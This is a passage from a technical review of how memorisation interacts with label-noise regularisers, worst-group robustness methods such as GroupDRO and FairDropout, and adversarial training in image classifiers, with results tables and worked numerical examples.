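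Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-train to Gain*, compared ImageNet weights with pretraining on the classifier's own training images without their labels. Their main method trains the network to give two altered versions of an image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. They pretrained this way for 100 epochs, then trained on the noisy CIFAR-10 labels for ten.

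| Starting weights | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% | 59.5% | 27.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 89.4% | 87.3% | 81.9% | 74.0% | 33.7% |
| Pretrained on the same images | 88.6% | 86.5% | 82.8% | 77.5% | 57.2% |

Up to about 40% label noise, ImageNet weights work as well as pretraining on the classifier's own training images, and they need no extra pretraining. On datasets with human labels, this pretraining gained 4.4 points over random weights on CIFAR-10N with 9% noise, 6.0 on CIFAR-10N with 40% noise, and 3.7 on CIFAR-100N. On Clothing1M, 20 epochs of it were enough to beat ImageNet weights.

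Because ten epochs of training leave little time to memorise, Szczecina and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise. The pretrained network still overfitted, but more slowly and from a higher peak. Pretraining only delays memorisation, so the developer still needs a stopping rule or another regulariser.

### Matching the method to the data

The first choice of regulariser should depend on what the developer knows about the label errors. With few errors, sharpness-aware minimisation is the safest option, since it does not lower accuracy when the labels are correct. In Luong and colleagues' runs on the original labels, it raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.1% to 79.2% on CIFAR-100. When the errors are between easily confused classes, early-learning regularisation has the best evidence, provided that the true class is still the most common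 label. When errors are heavy and spread evenly, mixup and pretraining on the same images give large gains. The random-label-head regulariser helped on ImageNet but hurt on CIFAR-100, so it is harder to recommend without a trial.

None of these methods is likely to help much when the errors share a pattern, as when labellers mark distant cows as camels. The network's early predictions for those photos are already wrong, so a method that preserves early predictions also preserves the errors. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) reports that networks fit a wrong label as easily as a correct one when it remains plausible for a degraded image, and that methods fail if they rely on correct labels being easier to fit. Relabelling the affected photos is a better use of time.

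The choice also depends on compute. Robust losses and mixup add almost none to a training run. Early-learning regularisation stores one probability per class for every photo, or five million numbers for CIFAR-100. Sharpness-aware minimisation doubles the number of gradient computations, and computing a separate weight perturbation for every photo takes even more compute. In Szczecina and colleagues' experiments, 100 epochs of pretraining took about four hours on part of a graphics card, while the training that followed took ten minutes. Most of the gain came within 50 epochs, and the developer can reuse the pretrained network for every later run.

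Every method has at least one setting to tune, usually without clean labels. A noisy held-out set can be used for this under the same conditions as for early stopping. Reporting accuracy at the best epoch can overstate a method's performance. For Liu and colleagues' full method, accuracy at the best epoch was between 0.1 and 3.5 points higher than at the epoch selected with a validation set, and the difference was largest on CIFAR-10 with 90% noise.

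High test accuracy can also be misleading when the test labels are noisy. Galatolo and colleagues tested early-learning regularisation on product photos from an online shop, which estimated that 10–20% of its products were in the wrong category. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation raised test accuracy, measured against the shop's categories, from 78.8% to 93.4%. If the estimate holds for those photos and the errors are unpredictable, a perfect classifier would match only 80–90% of the shop's categories. Either the selected photos had fewer wrong labels than the rest, or the model learned to reproduce the sellers' mistakes.

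Planted errors give a more direct check, because the developer can compare what fraction of them the model memorises under each candidate setting. The regulariser is too weak if accuracy on the given training labels climbs well above the share of labels that are correct, and the model is underfitting if accuracy stays far below that share, as happened with normalised cross-entropy on CIFAR-100.

A regulariser that gives a low memorised fraction on planted errors may also stop the model from learning unusual photos with correct labels. The developer can check this on unusual photos whose labels two people confirmed in a review. If the regularised model misclassifies many of these in training while a plain model fits them, the regulariser is suppressing rare examples along with errors. The developer can then remove the regularisation term from the loss for these photos and keep it for the rest.

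## Testing whether less memorisation brings robustness to distribution shift

A regulariser that helps on familiar data may not help when the data change, and it matters how they change. Suppose a developer trains the animal classifier on photos from farms and zoos, in which one cow in twenty stands on sand. Later, the proportions of the same groups might change, so that half of the cows stand on sand. The model might also receive new kinds of input, such as drawings of cows. Or someone might make an adversarial change, altering a photo's pixels too slightly for a person to notice in order to make the model misclassify it. Most research on memorisation and robustness concerns changes in group proportions.

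### How to compare models fairly

Average accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Fazla and Hashemi trained networks on different tenths of the waterbirds data. A random tenth gave 96.7% average accuracy and 62.2% worst-group accuracy, while a tenth chosen for difficulty and variety gave 96.8% and 90.4%. Dharmasiri and colleagues found a similarly wide spread in worst-group accuracy among subsets with nearly the same average accuracy. A method can also raise worst-group accuracy at the expense of accuracy elsewhere. The developer should therefore train each method at several strengths and compare worst-group accuracy between models whose average accuracy is about equal.

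Average accuracy also needs a definition, because it depends on how the groups are weighted. Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of photos with the usual background and 70% of the exceptions. If 5% of the photos are exceptions, as in training, its average accuracy is 97.6%. If half are, as in the waterbirds test set, it is 84.5%. Dharmasiri and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, but not every paper does, and published averages for ordinary training on the waterbirds data include both 97.3% and 84.1%.

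Worst-group accuracy is noisy because the worst group is usually small. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 90% on them has a standard error of about 2 points, even without variation between training runs. Bayat and colleagues tried 16 random settings with one random seed, then repeated the best setting with ten seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation, which is a good minimum. In their runs the standard deviation was often about 1 point, but it reached 4.8 for one method on MultiNLI.

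A comparison should also state which methods had group labels and what the labels were used for, even if only to choose settings and the stopping epoch. GroupDRO, which trains for the worst group, shows how much this access matters. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% for GroupDRO on CelebA when it had group labels. *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) lists 68.3% from the same benchmark when it had only class labels.

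### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while GroupDRO looks for the model with the smallest value of

max over q of Σ q_g × (average loss in group g),

where the weights q_g are at least zero and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice the weights change gradually. After each batch, the computer multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1, where η sets the speed. Suppose the four groups of cows and camels start with equal weights, the usual groups have a loss of 0.05, the exceptions have a loss of 3, and η is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same for ten batches, the two exceptional groups would hold 95% of the weight.

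This works only while the exceptions have a high loss. An overparameterised network can memorise them, and then every group's loss is close to zero and reweighting the groups has almost no effect. Bayat and colleagues note that GroupDRO often needs early stopping or stronger weight decay than usual, and that it can otherwise perform like ordinary training.

They illustrate the reason with logistic regression on 100 artificial points in two classes. Ordinary training approached the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Cutting the weight of about a quarter of the points to a tenth changed the path of gradient descent but not the boundary it approached.

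### Memorisation-aware training

GroupDRO also needs a group label for every training photo. Memorisation-aware training, which Bayat and colleagues designed, replaces these labels with predictions for photos that a model has not trained on:

1. Train two models with Pezeshki and colleagues' cross-prediction procedure. For each photo, record the logits of the model that did not train on it.
2. Divide these logits by a temperature τ and apply softmax to get held-out probabilities.
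3. For each class that the models predict, calculate how the labels of those photos are distributed.
4. Use these distributions to convert each photo's held-out probabilities into calibrated ones, p̄.
5. Train a new model on the cross-entropy loss of softmax(logits + ln p̄).
6. Keep the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Leave out the shift ln p̄ when classifying new photos.

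Of the 1,000 photos, half show cows and half show camels, and 50 show an animal on the other's usual background. If the held-out models use only the background, 95% of the photos they classify as cows are cows. A cow on grass then gets a p̄ of 0.95 for cow, and a cow on sand gets 0.05.

Suppose the new model has learned nothing and gives every class the same logit. After the shift, the probability of the label is 0.95 for a usual photo and 0.05 for an exception. The 950 usual photos pull the model towards the background with a total strength of 47.5, and the 50 exceptions pull it away with the same strength. All 1,000 photos pull it towards the animal, with a total strength of 95. With the shift, the two background pulls cancel from the start, whereas in ordinary training they cancel only after the model has learned the background rule.

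Bayat and colleagues also argue that a shift is more reliable than reweighting, because a shift led to a different boundary in the test with 100 points. However, the shift in that test grew in proportion to the model's weights, whereas the shift in memorisation-aware training is fixed, at 2.9 between the two logits in the example. Once a model fits a photo well, adding a constant to the photo's score multiplies its loss by a constant, which is a form of reweighting. So memorisation-aware training probably needs early stopping for the same reason as GroupDRO.

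The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | validation | 97.3 / 72.6 | 82.4 / 67.9 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 83.1 / 69.5 |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 90.2 / 86.5 | 80.6 / 73.4 | 93.1 / 88.3 | 84.2 / 73.8 |
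| Last-layer reweighting | validation | 94.2 / 90.4 | 81.4 / 73.4 | 91.3 / 82.0 | 89.8 / 68.7 |
| Memorisation-aware training | validation | 90.4 / 88.1 | 79.4 / 74.6 | 92.4 / 90.5 | 84.3 / 74.0 |
| GroupDRO on discovered groups | none | 89.3 / 88.1 | 75.8 / 72.1 | 91.4 / 89.1 | 84.4 / 72.2 |
| Memorisation-aware training | none | 90.4 / 88.1 | 79.6 / 73.0 | 92.3 / 89.9 | 85.7 / 68.1 |

Memorisation-aware training raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% on the waterbirds data and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. Last-layer reweighting, which retrains the final layer with more weight on poorly predicted examples, did better on the waterbirds data, as did logit correction, at 90.5%. Without validation labels, memorisation-aware training lost six points on CivilComments and fell below GroupDRO on discovered groups.

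Average accuracy fell on three of the four datasets. The seven-point drop on the waterbirds data is uncertain, because Bayat and colleagues list an average of 83.5% for ordinary training tuned without group labels. The two baselines probably weight the groups differently. Even so, a model with 90.4% on the balanced test set and 88.1% on its worst group can reach at most about 93% on photos with the training mix, so accuracy on that mix likely fell by around five points or more.

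Whether the robust model's lower accuracy on usual photos is worth accepting depends on how common exceptions are among new photos. Suppose the ordinary model scores 99% on usual photos and 70% on exceptions, and the robust model scores 91% and 89%. The robust model is more accurate overall only if exceptions make up more than about 30% of new photos.

### Giving memorisation its own units

Nanfack and Belilovsky tried to limit memorisation inside the network. They trained a 50-layer network on CelebA in the ordinary way and took 100 photos of blond men, the smallest group, and 100 of other people. For each photo they removed channels one at a time until the prediction flipped, choosing channels that mattered for that photo but not for others. Predictions for blond men flipped after considerably fewer removals. In about three quarters of cases, removing the channels found for one blond man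 raised worst-group accuracy on the test set.

Their method, FairDropout, adapts example-tied dropout, which Maini and colleagues developed for label noise in small networks. With the settings used on CelebA, a layer of 1,000 units has 200 general units that are active for every photo. Each photo also gets a fixed random selection of 160 of the other 800 units, and each of these 800 is active in training only for the photos it was assigned to. The aim is for the network to store a photo's details in the units selected for that photo. It then classifies new photos with only the 200 general units.

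On CelebA, the trained network had a worst-group test accuracy of about 45% with the extra units switched on and about 80% with them off. Both figures come from the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain the gap. With the units off, no group's accuracy fell below about 80%, so the network was not simply labelling everyone blond. However, the units are less specific to single photos than the name suggests. With these settings, each extra unit is used for a fifth of the training set, more than 32,000 photos, and only the combination of units is specific to a photo.

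The next table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, when neither training nor validation uses group labels. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors, and MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays, with groups defined by race and gender. The first row swaps the figures that Nanfack and Belilovsky print for CelebA and the waterbirds data. Park and colleagues list 69.1%, with the same standard deviation, for the waterbirds data.

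| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MetaShift | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.6% | 69.1% | 82.1% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| FairDropout | 75.6% | 77.8% | 85.9% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 73.7% | 89.0% | 81.4% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| FairDropout, then retraining the last layer | 77.6% | 89.9% | 87.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |

FairDropout beat ordinary training on every dataset, though by only two points on the X-rays. The gain depends on the settings. When each photo was assigned a tenth of the extra units, raising the share of general units from 20% to 50% lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 71.7% to 56.1%, about the same as with ordinary training.

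### Larger learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at different learning rates, which set the size of each gradient step. They trained mostly until the networks fitted every training label and without weight decay. Higher rates gave better accuracy on test sets where a spurious correlation from the training data no longer held, both for small networks on artificial images and for a pretrained transformer on CelebA and the waterbirds data.

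Their explanation is that large steps make the logits grow quickly, so while the model still relies on the shortcut, it becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions, which then dominate the gradient. Suppose a model classifies animal photos by background alone, and the training set has 975 photos with the usual background and 25 exceptions. If the background adds 1 to the logit of the matching class, the exceptions supply about 6% of the total size of the gradients. This share rises to 34% if the background adds 3, and to 79% if it adds 5. Small steps would settle at about 3.7, where the gradients from the two groups cancel. A large step can overshoot to 5, after which the exceptions push the model strongly away from the background and towards the animal.

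In their experiments, accuracy without the shortcut correlated very strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that the exceptions reached during training. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the learning rate may affect the two separately. On robustness and compressibility together, tuning the learning rate did at least as well as changing batch size, weight decay or momentum, or using adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation. Raising the rate stops helping once training becomes unstable. A developer should therefore tune the ordinary model's learning rate, up to just below that point, before crediting a special method with a gain.

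### Training on a selected tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi change the data but not the training method. They use two models to compute two cumulative losses for each photo, one for the spurious feature and one for the core feature. They then split the photos by spurious-feature loss into a high-loss group, which should contain the exceptions, and a low-loss group. To build the subset, they take photos from the high-loss group first and fill the remaining places from the low-loss group, choosing either the photos whose core feature is easiest to learn or, for small subsets, a spread from easy to hard.

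The table shows average and worst-group accuracy after ordinary training with balanced classes. In UrbanCars-B, a model classifies cars as urban or country, and the cars appear on urban or country backgrounds.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photos | 98.0 / 81.2 | 76.0 / 56.6 | 87.3 / 73.2 | 83.3 / 66.0 |
| Random tenth | 96.7 / 62.2 | 24.8 / 1.8 | 81.8 / 66.0 | 76.1 / 51.1 |
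| Tenth with the highest early error norm | 89.5 / 88.1 | 76.6 / 52.7 | 59.6 / 35.2 | 56.6 / 28.5 |
| Random tenth, balanced by group | 93.7 / 92.7 | 87.6 / 71.7 | 81.1 / 70.1 | 86.6 / 84.0 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's tenth | 92.8 / 91.9 | 91.8 / 83.4 | 85.0 / 79.4 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

Training on their subset, which needs no group labels, gave better worst-group performance than training on the full dataset every time. Picking the hardest photos with a standard score was much less reliable. It helped on the waterbirds data but lowered performance by more than 35 points on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B.

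Dharmasiri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion across ten datasets. They measure bias as the largest value of P(a | y)/P(a), where y is a class and a is a spurious feature, so a balanced set has a bias of 1. If 95% of cows stand on grass but half of all animals do, the bias is 1.9. Subsets of difficult examples sometimes had less bias, but lower bias did not reliably make the trained model more robust.

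### Less memorisation or different group weights?

In Bayat and colleagues' experiments, GroupDRO also lowered the self-influence of the exceptions, though less than memorisation-aware training did. They take this as a sign that memorisation was limiting accuracy on new photos. But if a network fits every training photo, any rise in a group's accuracy on new photos, whatever its cause, narrows the group's generalisation gap and so lowers its average memorisation score. Raising worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% would lower that group's score from about 0.27 to 0.12.

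Much of the gain seems to come from reweighting the groups. Over the four datasets, memorisation-aware training without group labels averaged 79.8% worst-group accuracy, within a point of GroupDRO on discovered groups. Both methods get their information from the same kind of held-out model. Dividing by the temperatures that Bayat and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, turns a difference of 0.5 between two held-out logits into a difference of between 5 and 500. The held-out probabilities are then close to 0 or 1, so the shift depends on little more than which class the held-out model chose, which in effect assigns the photos to groups.

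The data-removal results support the same conclusion. A random tenth of the data, balanced by group, did slightly better than Fazla and Hashemi's selection on waterbirds and equally well on UrbanCars-B. Their method keeps the photos that an ordinary model would memorise and discards mostly typical ones, so it cannot work by removing memorised points. Balancing the groups while training on all the waterbirds photos raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 90.0% without lowering average accuracy.

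Park and colleagues' theory does not include memorisation. They average the network's internal representations within each group, then subtract these averages to get a background direction (cows on grass minus cows on sand) and an animal direction (cows minus camels on the same background). Under their assumptions, the worst-group error is usually Φ(S/2 − C/2), where S and C measure how strongly the classifier uses the background and the animal, and Φ is the normal distribution function. With C = 3, removing the background (S from 1 to 0) would cut the error from 16% to 7%. Adding a penalty based on these quantities to a worst-group loss gave 91.2% accuracy on the waterbirds data, against 78.6% for GroupDRO, but only 73.6% against 73.1% on coloured digits.

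Memorisation still matters because it determines whether group weights have any effect. Reweighting fails when the network can bring the exceptions' loss to zero using details unique to each one. Limiting memorisation without reweighting also fails. With ordinary training on the waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy was far lower after early stopping than after the network had fitted every photo. The strongest evidence that memorisation does harm by itself comes from FairDropout, where switching off units in a trained network raised worst-group accuracy without group weights. The remaining, general units may have learned differently, though, because the other units were present during training.

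A developer could separate the two effects by training models with and without group weights, each with and without a limit on memorisation such as strong weight decay. If the limit helps only the models trained with group weights, it helps by keeping those weights effective. If it also helps the unweighted models at equal average accuracy, less memorisation has a benefit of its own. None of the studies described here trained all four kinds of model at matched average accuracy.

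### What a limit costs rare kinds

Limiting memorisation may help a classifier recognise cows on sand but hurt it on the Highland cow, since by the long-tail argument lone examples are worth memorising. Differential privacy can quantify this conflict because it limits how much any one training point can affect a model. With a privacy parameter ε, including a point can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Suppose models trained without the Highland cow classify it correctly 5% of the time. With ε = 1, models trained with it can be right at most 14% of the time. With two Highland cow photos the limit is 37%, and with three there is practically no limit. The guarantee therefore hardly restricts learning from 56 waterbirds on land, but it prevents a model from learning much from a single example. The noise that private training adds would lower accuracy further.

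Compressing a network also leaves it less room to store details of individual examples. Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained at high learning rates kept more of their accuracy when 10% to 90% of their units or filters were removed, so robustness to a shortcut and compressibility can improve together. They measured accuracy on whole test sets, so we can learn little from it about rare kinds of example.

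### New combinations and new kinds of input

Memorised rare features can help with inputs unlike any in training. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves this for a linear model with more features than training points. Each example combines a few features, and most examples contain at most one rare feature. The examples with only common features determine the common weights. If the common features of another example contribute 3 and its label is 5, its one rare feature must contribute 2, give or take the label noise. A model that fits the example exactly learns this from a single occurrence. It can then predict the label of an example with two rare features that never appeared together in training, with a squared error that grows roughly in proportion to the label noise and the number of rare features.

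They tested the idea with networks that add up three handwritten digits. The training set also contained ten unfamiliar characters, each standing for a number from 0 to 9 and appearing once. The test examples combined two of these characters.

| Network | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each image separately, adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Reads each separately, combines them with a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
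| Reads each separately, combines them with two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Reads all three images together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Strong weight decay raised the training loss only to between 0.02 and 0.05, but it multiplied the test loss of the first three networks by 5 to 16. Memorising helped only networks whose design let them combine what they had stored. The test reused the character images from training, so it did not check whether the networks would recognise a character in another person's handwriting. The experiment also compared no weight decay with a single, very strong setting, and a milder one might have raised the test loss less. Zhou and colleagues add that memorising can hurt when a rare feature has a wrong label or occurs with a spurious feature.

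Evidence about entirely new kinds of input is weaker. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, recorded which connections in a fully connected layer carried a large share of the signal, and measured how much this pattern differed between classes. On ImageNet, the average difference was 0.365 for a network trained on true labels, 0.012 for one that had memorised random labels, and 0.008 for an untrained one. On ImageNet-R, which contains stylised versions of ImageNet objects, the difference for the network trained on true labels fell to 0.064. In two other architectures, it fell by about two thirds or more.

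So memorising random labels and being tested on unfamiliar styles are both associated with poorly separated classes. But Khaitan and Banerjee did not vary memorisation among networks trained on true labels, so their results do not show that less memorisation would improve accuracy on the stylised images. Their second measure, variation within classes measured by entropy, is also hard to interpret, because they describe it as falling with training while their table shows it rising for all three architectures. To test whether less memorisation helps with this kind of shift, a developer would have to train the same network with several strengths of a regulariser and compare accuracy on drawings among versions with matched accuracy on ordinary photos.

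### Adversarial changes

Adversarial training replaces each training image with a version altered, within a fixed limit, to raise the loss as much as possible. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after they are altered in this way. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how hard examples, which models often misclassify during training, affect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

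They trained one model on all 50,000 images and another without the hardest 5,000. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those 5,000 images, and the second about 0%. The hard images therefore have memorisation scores near the maximum, at least when all 5,000 are left out together. Models trained without the easiest 5,000 images still classified many of them correctly under attack. After a planned cut in the learning rate, the network started to fit the hard images, and robust test accuracy began to fall at the same time. Accuracy on the easy images barely changed.

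| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.5 points. Removing more than about a fifth lowered robust accuracy again. The gain was smaller for weaker attacks, and the best fraction to remove varied with the size of the attack. Memorising hard images therefore seems to help ordinary accuracy, as the long-tail argument predicts, and to hurt robustness to attacks.

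Lee and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the strong assumption that the only feature of a hard image that survives an attack is one that works on the training copy alone. Their experiments partly support it. A network trained adversarially on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 8.7% robust accuracy, worse than guessing, while one trained on the 10,000 easiest reached 39.6%. Giving the hardest 5,000 images random labels left robust accuracy about the same, so any robustness the model gains from them does not depend on correct labels.

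Lee and colleagues smoothed the labels of the hardest training images, which is less drastic than deleting the images. Robust accuracy rose about as much as with removal, and accuracy on unaltered images fell only slightly. Smoothing the labels of easy images lowered robust accuracy. They therefore propose smoothing each label in proportion to the difficulty of its image, which avoids choosing a cut-off between hard and easy.
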